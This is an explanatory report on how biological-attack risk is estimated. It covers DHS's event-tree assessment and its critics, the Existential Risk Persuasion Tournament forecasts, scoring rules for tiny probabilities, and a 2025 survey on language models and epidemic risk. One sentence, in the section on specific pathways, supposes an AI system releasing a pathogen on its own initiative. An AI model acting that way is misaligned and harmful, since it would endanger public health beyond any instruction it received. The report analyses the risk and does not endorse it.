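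To rank the agents, DHS multiplied the probability that attackers would use each one by the expected number of deaths, then divided by the total for all 28 so that the scores added up to 1. In a ranking of only methods A and B, if both would kill equally many people but attackers were five times as likely to use A, A would score 0.83 and B 0.17. The scores don't show the annual risk or the number of deaths. The committee pointed out that if cheap detectors, combined with sheltering and quarantine, cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published scores would change. It also wanted the ranking to show how likely the experts thought attackers were to choose each agent, since the experts had assigned about 80% of that probability to three agents. DHS replied that the White House and its own leaders had asked for relative risk, and that restoring the absolute figures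 would take the "push of a button".

### What happens when the defender blocks a path

The main objection was to the twelve stages at which the attacker chooses. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists can study the defences and pick whatever they leave unprotected. The National Research Council therefore concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

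Suppose that in the invented tree the government finds a way to stop every attack by method A. The experts' 80% and 20% don't change, so the calculation removes branch A and leaves branch B at 0.5%, which cuts the computed risk by 83%. But a group that realises A won't work will probably use B instead. If it always does, the real risk is 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%, a fall of only 14%. Anyone using the tree to decide whether the defence was worth its cost would overestimate its benefit sixfold.

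The size of the tree's error depends on how easily attackers can switch methods. If half of the groups that would have used A move to B and the rest give up, the risk is 1.5%. A group that has spent years learning one method may not be able to switch, and then the original calculation is right. The tree contains no information about which of these cases applies.

The same flaw appears when the facts about an agent change. If scientists discovered that one of the 28 agents was far deadlier than they had thought, its expected deaths would go up, but the estimated probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same until somebody asked the experts again.

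The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposes three replacement models. The simplest turns the tree into a decision tree, in which the attacker chooses whichever option does the most expected damage. In the invented example, if both methods would kill the same number of people, the attacker always uses A at first, for a risk of 3%, and always uses B once A is blocked, for a risk of 2.5%. In the second model, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the harm with whatever is already in place. The third is a game-theoretic model, and the committee didn't yet know how long it would take to run on a problem of realistic size.

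The 2006 assessment also contained arithmetic mistakes. One stage estimated how many attacks a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it. If each attack after the first has a 90% chance of getting through, the expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10. The assessment's formula gives 1.25, and the contractor's later correction gives 91. DHS admitted to one of the mistakes the committee alleged, and said it hadn't affected the results.

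The committee unanimously advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had fixed it. It also wanted a smaller tree with fewer stages. (A model of a lone attacker from GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, manages with six parameters.)

### An attacker who does research

Brown and Cox (2011) took the objection further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Gerald Brown had served on the committee. He and Cox argue that even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can give the wrong probabilities, because an attacker acts on information the experts may not have.

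Publishing a ranking of likely attacks can make it wrong. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood, an attacker who has seen the list might avoid the top two as too well defended and the bottom two as too hard, which makes the third the most likely. Another attacker might trust the experts and copy their first choice. In that case a list in random order would have been just as accurate, because the attacker would have copied its first choice too.

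Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack, which cuts its toll to 100,000, or protect against both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000. Since B looks better to the attacker, a conventional analysis assigns a 100% probability to the attacker choosing B and spends the whole budget on defending against it.

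But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker tries A. The expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures, are as follows.

| Defence | Attacker can't research B | Attacker can research B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

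A defender who knows which column applies should choose the defence with the lower figure in it, but one who doesn't know can choose the defence whose worst case is less bad, which here means splitting the budget. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation. However, splitting the budget doubles the expected deaths if the attacker turns out to be unable to do the research.

Past attacks can mislead in the same way, even when there are plenty of them. In another invented example, 46% of type A attacks had succeeded and only 11% of type B, yet B was more likely to succeed for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers had succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, and ordinary attackers in 5% and 10%. A had the higher overall rate because elite attackers had nearly always used it, while ordinary ones had mostly used B. Someone who looked only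 at the overall rates would defend against A, but pushing attackers from A to B would raise the success rate. The real record of biological attacks has only a handful of cases, too few for anyone to detect a pattern like this.

### The case for keeping the probabilities

DHS had two good answers to the committee. One was that its analysts had considered what terrorists want and how they decide, and that their probabilities reflected this. The other was that the committee's models assume too much of the attacker. To choose the most damaging attack, a group has to know which early choices will lead to the most deaths, and DHS remarked that even the US government can't always predict that after a decade of modelling. The terrorists' choice depends on the damage they expect, and hardly any data exist on their expectations. The committee itself described the three-move model as very conservative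 for the defender, because it has the defender prepare for the worst possible attack.

DHS also said it had run a simpler analysis in parallel, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the tree's priorities. This is mildly reassuring about the ranking, but two methods can agree because they rely on the same judgements.

The fullest defence came from Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. Barry Ezell and his co-author Detlof von Winterfeldt had already written a technical note that DHS used against the committee. Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists are intelligent and may adapt to defences, but argue that every probability depends on what the person giving it currently knows, whether it concerns terrorists or a reactor. On this view, an analyst who gives method A a probability of 80% is summarising the present intelligence and should revise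 the figure when the intelligence changes. They see expected losses as a useful first indicator of risk, and suggest also using game theory and other models to account for an adversary who adapts.

This argument reasonably supports the 2.9% in the invented tree, which describes the risk under today's defences, but it doesn't justify the 0.5%. To correct that figure, analysts would have to estimate how likely the group would be to use method B if method A were blocked. An event tree can include that estimate, so the method can be repaired, but each combination of defences would need its own estimates. Ten defences that the government could adopt or reject make 1,024 combinations, and no panel of experts will work through the whole tree that many times. A model of how attackers choose can fill in the estimates, but analysts must still judge what the attackers want and know.

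JASON's 2009 warning about testing forecasts of rare events against the past applies to both the committee's models and the DHS tree, so checking which kind of model predicts attacks better can't settle the argument. Some of the assumptions are easier to examine. The committee recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. Such an exercise could show whether the players switch methods when one is blocked, although they may be better or worse at it than real terrorists.

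### What DHS did next

After the review, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions. It kept relative risk in the 2008 edition, using a revised formula that a committee member had helped develop. It also consulted more widely. *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes new working groups of specialists from across the government, including one of intelligence experts who reviewed the threat data. By then DHS had added separate assessments for chemical weapons and for radiological and nuclear weapons, along with an integrated one for all CBRN attacks.

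The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined the common formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequences. It accepted the three as a way of thinking about risk but found that multiplying them was not an adequate way to calculate the risk of terrorism. In the invented tree, blocking method A reduces one vulnerability and so increases the threat from method B, an effect that multiplying separate estimates would miss.

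The assessments seem to have had limited influence on planning. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reported that more than 20 assessments done since 2004 had together cost at least $70 million but had directly informed only 2 of 12 response plans.

Public documents don't show which method DHS uses today. A working draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) took its figures for CBRN attacks from the 2011 integrated assessment, which still used probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes event trees. The draft omits the estimated probabilities of these attacks because they are classified as secret.

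## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the difficulty of stating very small probabilities

The US government keeps its probabilities for CBRN attacks secret, but the Forecasting Research Institute published the forecasts from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament asked participants how likely pathogens, nuclear weapons, AI or other causes were to kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly everyone, by 2100. Many answers were far below 1%. A companion survey of the public showed that answers to such questions can differ by a factor of several hundred thousand depending on how researchers ask them.

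### Four months of forecasting and argument

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had done well on questions that resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that about 500 people applied to take part as experts, and that research assistants judged who counted as an expert in which field.

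Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Williams cautions that they don't represent the field, because the institute advertised the tournament partly through organisations that work on existential risk. People who already worried about extinction were therefore more likely to hear about it.

The forecasting had four stages. Participants first answered alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw what other teams had forecast and could revise again. Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

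The call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000 for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Teammates voted on whose explanations were most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. The organisers also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, when they would know how accurate the short-range forecasts were.

Few participants changed their minds. On extinction caused by AI, the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the experts' median was still about eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. On questions about the distant future, participants had little risk of being embarrassed by the result.

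The participants never debated the worst pathogen scenarios. A written explanation of how a pathogen could kill billions might help an attacker, so the organisers moved those questions into private surveys before and after the tournament and asked for estimates, but not the reasoning behind them. This was sensible, but it means nobody can look up why the estimates differed so much.

### A hundredfold disagreement about extinction

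The table's figures for the deaths of more than 1% of humanity come from the last stage of the main tournament. The rest come from the final private survey, which 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed. The deaths had to occur within five years, except for extinction, which meant a world population below 5,000.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters, median | Biorisk experts, median | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
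|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% | 3.63% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

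On engineered pathogens, the experts and superforecasters disagree mostly about how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of about one in three for the experts and one in 80 for the superforecasters.

Vasco Grilo, commenting on a post by the institute, pointed out that a fall in population to 5,000 people means the death of 99.99994% of humanity. Grilo guessed that many forecasters were picturing smaller losses, of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive.

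The experts' 1% is the median of seven answers, so it could have changed a lot if one or two more experts had dropped out. But dropouts don't fully explain the figure, because all 14 biorisk experts answered the survey before the tournament, and their median was only slightly lower. The superforecasters' median fell by a factor of about ten between the two surveys. The two groups therefore ended further apart on this question, although the four-month tournament was designed to bring them together.

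The superforecasters gave a 3.63% probability that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, far below the 20% to 24% that several teams got by extending the historical rate. Most forecasters adjusted that rate downwards, usually because of modern medicine.

The two groups gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, about 0.004%, so the experts weren't more pessimistic about every risk. Karger takes this as a sign that the groups can agree when there is a usable base rate, and that their disagreements on other risks have some other source.

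Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), weighed the benefits of faster science against the dangers of new technology. The annual extinction risk Clancy derived from the experts' answers was 143 times the risk derived from the superforecasters' answers, a large enough difference to change whether faster science looks desirable. Clancy preferred the superforecasters' estimates. In such cases, Karger advises checking whether the conclusion depends on which group is right and, if it does, being less confident in it.

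### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When it asked for percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%).

The institute then gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI was now 1 in 30 million.

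The figure of 1 in 15 million doesn't establish what the public really believes. The tournament's two groups agreed on a risk of about 1 in 25,000 from natural causes alone, which is 600 times as high and covers only part of the total. Many respondents probably had no particular number in mind, thought extinction was unlikely, and chose an answer that sounded unlikely in the format they were given. That could be 5% on a scale of percentages, but one in many millions on a list that includes lightning strikes and future presidents.

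A journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Karger recalls that Khan said she had to be an optimist and then gave a figure of about 15%.

The survey can't show whether the odds or the examples made the difference, because the Forecasting Research Institute introduced both at once. Two readers commenting on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which mattered more. One proposed testing this by giving some people the rare examples written as percentages and others everyday examples, such as the roll of a die, written as odds.

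The examples had some effect. When the institute later removed the rarest ones, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was at least as unlikely as any example they had been shown, in which case their answers were not estimates of its probability.

### Other ways in which a question shapes a small number

People tend to avoid the ends of a scale. If someone who believes 0.01% has to give a whole percentage, the nearest choices are 0% and 1%, and 1% overstates the belief a hundredfold. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical specialists who were uncomfortable marking probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1, because it gave them so little to go by. The researchers instead asked them to picture 100 patients with the disease and count those with a certain characteristic, but the disease was so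 rare that picturing that many was difficult or even impossible.

According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, between 3% and 6% of the answers to the tournament's extinction questions were exactly zero, and most of the zeros came from superforecasters.

Estimates also depend on the answer options a questionnaire lists, because people tend to spread their probability fairly evenly over them, a habit psychologists call partition dependence. A list with one option for everything below 1% will usually draw higher answers than a list with five options in that range. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose letting forecasters choose their own cut-off points instead, for example by naming the death tolls that match likelihoods of 25%, 1% and 0.1%.

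Splitting an event into alternatives, known as unpacking, often raises the total probability people give it. Someone's estimates for a war in each region of the world might add up to more than their estimate for a war anywhere, because naming a region brings to mind ways a war could start there. In an invented example, a person gives a 1% chance to a disastrous engineered epidemic. Asked separately about one caused by governments, terrorists or a laboratory accident, the same person says 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.4%, which add up to 1.5%.

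Splitting an event into steps that must all happen usually lowers the estimate. If each of five steps has a 20% chance given the earlier ones, the whole event has a 0.032% chance, and few people would give a number that low if they judged the event as a whole. Karger and colleagues recommend diagrams of such steps to keep forecasters from rushing into tiny probabilities without noticing their assumptions. But the analyst chooses how many steps to draw, and adding steps without raising the probability of each lowers the result.

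### Whether skilled forecasters have the same problem

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement of the results, guessed that the change of format would sway the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts already had considered views on these risks, and superforecasters should be more used to converting between percentages and odds. A reader replied that the effect could still be large. If the change moved superforecasters a thousand times less than it moved the public, their answers would still shift by a factor of 750.

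The seven biorisk experts gave a median of 0.01% for extinction from natural pathogens and 1% for engineered ones, in the same survey and format. They were evidently able to write down a number well below 1% when they believed it, so the format alone doesn't explain their higher answer about engineered pathogens. But both groups cut their figure for natural pathogens by a factor of about ten between the two surveys. No obvious change in the threat from natural pathogens in the summer of 2022 would justify this, so the figures were probably never very firm.

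A superforecaster's record does not settle the question either. Karger says that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), replying to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and others, say that the superforecasting programme was never meant to assess extreme risks. Philip Tetlock and his collaborators designed it to help intelligence analysts, which required questions that resolve quickly. They describe its goal as predicting as many real events as possible with few false alarms, whereas Taleb would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a disaster.

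The direct test would be to ask superforecasters and experts the same questions in both formats. In September 2024, Karger said the institute hadn't done this. It had announced a broader study of low-probability methods a year earlier. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) proposed checking whether top forecasters contradict themselves when judging very rare events, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities. Morris also mentioned testing comparisons, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

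Karger demonstrated the idea on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. Hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000 led Rodriguez to raise the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the real figure of about 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, but researchers could run thousands of such trials on causes of death whose rates are known.

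By the time of the interview, Pavel Atanasov had begun a large experiment of this kind with the institute. Answers from the first few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate low probabilities than others, though Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. When the institute summarised the tournament's accuracy in 2025, it still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as "coming soon".

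People disagree about what to do with forecasts this small. Morris describes an argument that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat a catastrophe with the lower forecast as though it had the higher one. Stan Pinsent objected in a comment that the mistakes probably run mostly one way, since people who mean 0.000001% are much more likely to say 0.001% than the reverse. The public survey's answers in percentages give his objection some support, but its answers in odds may have erred the other way.

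### Specific dangers that don't match the total

Besides the overall risk from pathogens, the tournament asked forecasters about specific ways a biological disaster might happen. For these questions, they estimated the expected number of events rather than a probability.

| Question | Superforecasters, median | Biorisk experts, median |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
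| Biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Biological attacks that kill at least 100,000 by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |

The figures for attacks add the median for attacks by governments to the median for attacks by everyone else. The two groups are fairly close on laboratory escapes and smaller attacks, and the experts expect fewer of the largest attacks. Yet the experts' probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen is 100 times as high, even though an attack or an accident seems by far the most likely source of such a pathogen.

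Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular pathways, or that the experts may have had in mind pathways the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own initiative. The tournament defined non-state actors as individuals, groups and organisations, so an expert might reasonably have left such a release out of the count of attacks.

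The dates could also explain part of the mismatch. The questions about pathways stopped at 2050 and the question about extinction ran to 2100, so an expert who expected the danger after 2050 could give both answers without contradiction. Some experts may have written 0 for the largest attacks because they were thinking of a whole number. Someone who puts the chance of one such attack at 5% should answer 0.05, but 0 is a natural reply to "how many?". A median of zero means only that at least half of the respondents answered zero, so the rest could have been very worried.

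Comparing each expert's answers across questions could separate some of these explanations. If those who gave 1% or more for extinction also expected large attacks, the mismatch comes from the use of medians. If they expected no such attacks, the organisers could ask them what would cause the extinction. The private survey didn't ask this because the organisers were afraid of getting detailed answers.

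### Why the usual score hardly notices

Forecasting contests usually reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The most common is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

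If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast, so the penalty for being wrong is (q − p)². Suppose the true risk of an epidemic is 1.5% and a forecaster says 0.3%. The penalty is 0.012², or 0.000144. If a $1,000 bonus depended on the score, with each 0.001 worth a dollar, understating the risk fivefold would cost the forecaster 14 cents on average.

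If the true probability of an epidemic is 1.5%, a forecaster who says 0.3% will score slightly better than one who says 1.5% whenever no epidemic happens, which is 98.5% of the time. The accurate forecaster scores better only when the epidemic happens.

The logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses in a rescaled form, is more sensitive. In its plain form it is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0. The expected cost of saying q when the truth is p is

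p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The first term depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so understating a small risk fivefold is a serious error even though the gap is only 1.2 percentage points. The table compares this error with one of the same size in the middle of the probability scale and with the disagreement over extinction from engineered pathogens.

| True probability | Forecast | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic |
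|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2% | 50% | 0.000144 | 0.0003 |
| 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.000144 | 0.0122 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.000098 | 0.0362 |

By the Brier score, 0.3% instead of 1.5% is no worse than 50% instead of 51.2%. By the logarithmic score it is about 42 times as bad. If the biorisk experts were right about extinction, the Brier score would punish the superforecasters' hundredfold error less than it punishes someone who calls a 51.2% chance even. (Karger and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that is twice as large. This doubles every cost in that column and changes none of the comparisons.)

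Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for extreme risks, partly because it penalizes false certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens gets the worst possible Brier score but can recover on later questions. The same forecast gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Under logarithmic scoring, those who answered zero to the tournament's extinction questions would risk that score.

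However, no scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. Even with the logarithmic score, it would take centuries to distinguish an annual risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%.

Some people want scoring rules that punish underestimates of catastrophic risk more than overestimates, because missing a catastrophe is so much worse than a false alarm. Karger and colleagues oppose this because forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate, and policymakers would no longer know what the numbers meant. They think policymakers should give catastrophe extra weight when deciding what to do, after forecasters have reported what they believe. That seems right, since a government can act on a 0.3% risk without forecasters reporting it as 3%.

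### Paying people to predict each other

An accuracy bonus gives forecasters little incentive on questions that won't resolve for decades, since few people in 2022 cared about being paid in 2100. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring instead. The organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. They can score these predictions within days.

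The method relies on each forecaster expecting the other team to look for the truth. If the others are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right answer. But teams could do well by colluding, or by all settling on an obvious number such as 50%, so the organisers have to keep the teams apart and choose members who will make an effort.

Karger and other researchers tried a version of this on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would resolve soon. One group of 500 received no reward for accuracy, another earned money for forecasts close to the truth, and the third earned money for forecasts close to those of superforecasters. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. This is encouraging, but it only shows that the method works on questions where ordinary scoring also works and superforecasters are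 known to be good.

In the tournament, participants gave their own beliefs about the long-run risks and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only the predictions earned rewards, but the headline figures are the participants' own beliefs. The participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. People who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

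This gives some reason to trust the lower figures, because people who misjudge their colleagues may misjudge other things. But predicting what others think is a different skill from predicting what will happen. Someone with good grounds for thinking the risk is 1% could still know that most superforecasters say 0.01%. Reciprocal scoring would also preserve any bias that the whole group shares. If asking for percentages made everyone's answers a hundred times too high, forecasters would score best by predicting those inflated answers.

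Karger and colleagues accept that such scores are an imperfect stand-in. They would trust the scores only where using them makes estimates steadier or less biased, or helps predict events that can be checked. They also rule out contests on questions whose answers would help an attacker, which excludes much of what a biosecurity planner would most like to know.

### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The questions' subjects included bioweapons, nuclear weapons, AI and climate technology.

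The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

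Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks (standard tests) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
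| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Faster progress in AI makes all four results more likely, so they are far from independent. Together, they provide evidence closer in strength to a single result than to four independent ones, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

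The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Anyone who relies on the experts' forecasts of AI-enabled attacks has to decide whether their record on AI or on climate technology is the better guide.

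Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that predicts no change will score best on questions about unprecedented attacks every year until one happens. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the one that extends the trend.

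The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but these results gave it no basis for doing so.

One likely reason is that people who disagreed about extinction made similar forecasts for the next few years. Morris noticed this before any results came in and concluded that some of the short-run questions had failed as early signs of long-run danger. If someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 1% expect the same thing in 2024, nothing that happens that year can show which is right. Karger compares the forecasters' position to standing near the start of a curve that might stay flat or rise exponentially.

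Older forecasts with longer deadlines suggest that expertise helps with some subjects and not others. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The spread of nuclear weapons is arguably the closer parallel to biological attack, since both depend on who can master a difficult technology and who wants to. But a country's nuclear programme takes years and leaves signs that specialists can follow, which may not be true of a small group with a laboratory.

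The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths the World Health Organization will have declared by then. The superforecasters and the experts both expect about two, so the result is unlikely to show which group was more accurate.

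## The 2025 survey on language models and human-caused epidemics

The 2022 tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts on how language models might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. People often quote the survey's estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% a year without saying what the experts were asked.

### The questions and the people who answered them

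The institute recruited faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of a consortium for engineering biology, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Forty-six experts and 22 superforecasters completed the survey. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Judging by size and credentials, this was a stronger panel than the tournament's small group of biorisk experts.

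The respondents answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME magazine. Each gave a probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new probabilities for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a specified level of skill by early 2026. In the most quoted scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The test belongs to SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics.

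| Assumption | Risk in 2028, median expert |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar.

Oddly, the experts gave a higher estimate for the test result than for the influenza scenario. A good test score is dangerous mainly because the AI might help people do real laboratory work, and the influenza scenario assumes that it already does. The higher estimate suggests that the experts weren't working from a detailed model of how each skill would lead to an epidemic, though the two answers don't contradict each other. AI that rivals top virologists might help an attacker in other ways too, and a gap of a quarter of a percentage point could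 be noise in a sample of 46.

The 0.4% estimate is conditional on two sets of measures. The first is that AI companies keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their leading models private and guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The second is that the major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

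In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk, and the measures remove 0.85 points, or about nine-tenths of the increase. That fraction probably overstates how much of AI's contribution the measures remove, because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. For example, if the same measures would cut the risk to 0.15% in a world without the AI advance, AI would still add 0.25 points with the measures in place, so they would have removed about three-quarters of its contribution.

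### What a conditional forecast commits someone to

A conditional forecast reflects everything else that is likely to be true if the condition holds. If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, AI was probably advancing quickly in general, and an expert might raise the estimate because of what later systems could do by 2028. Governments might also be more alarmed and spend more on defences. The 1.5% estimate includes all these effects, so the experts did not say that skill at virology troubleshooting alone would multiply the risk by five.

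The baseline has to be consistent with the conditional forecast. If q is a person's probability that AI reaches the required score, then

overall risk = q × (risk if AI reaches it) + (1 − q) × (risk if it doesn't)

Someone who holds both of the survey's medians puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk if AI reaches the score at 1.5%. The table shows the risk that person must then assign if AI falls short.

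| Probability that AI reaches the score | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% |
| 5% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.17% |
| 20% | 0% |
| 30% | Impossible (it would be below zero) |

The person can put the probability that AI has reached the score at no more than 20%, which is 0.3 divided by 1.5. Even 20% is too high for almost anyone, because it implies that people can't cause such an epidemic in 2028 unless AI has reached the score. Someone who thinks the risk is at least 0.2% when AI hasn't reached the score can put that probability at no more than about 8%.

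Most participants expected AI to reach the score after 2030, so they presumably thought AI was unlikely to reach it by early 2026. Someone whose answers matched both medians and who shared that expectation could pass the test by a wide margin.

### Why the group's medians can fail the test

The test applies to one person's beliefs. A group's medians can fail it even if every member passes, as these three invented experts show.

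| | Probability that AI reaches the score | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| Expert B | 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Expert C | 5% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.3% |

The median forecasts are inconsistent with each other, even though each expert's own forecasts are consistent. A 50% chance of meeting the condition, multiplied by the median conditional forecast of 1.5%, contributes 0.75% to the overall risk, which is more than the entire median baseline of 0.3%. This happens because the two medians come from different experts.

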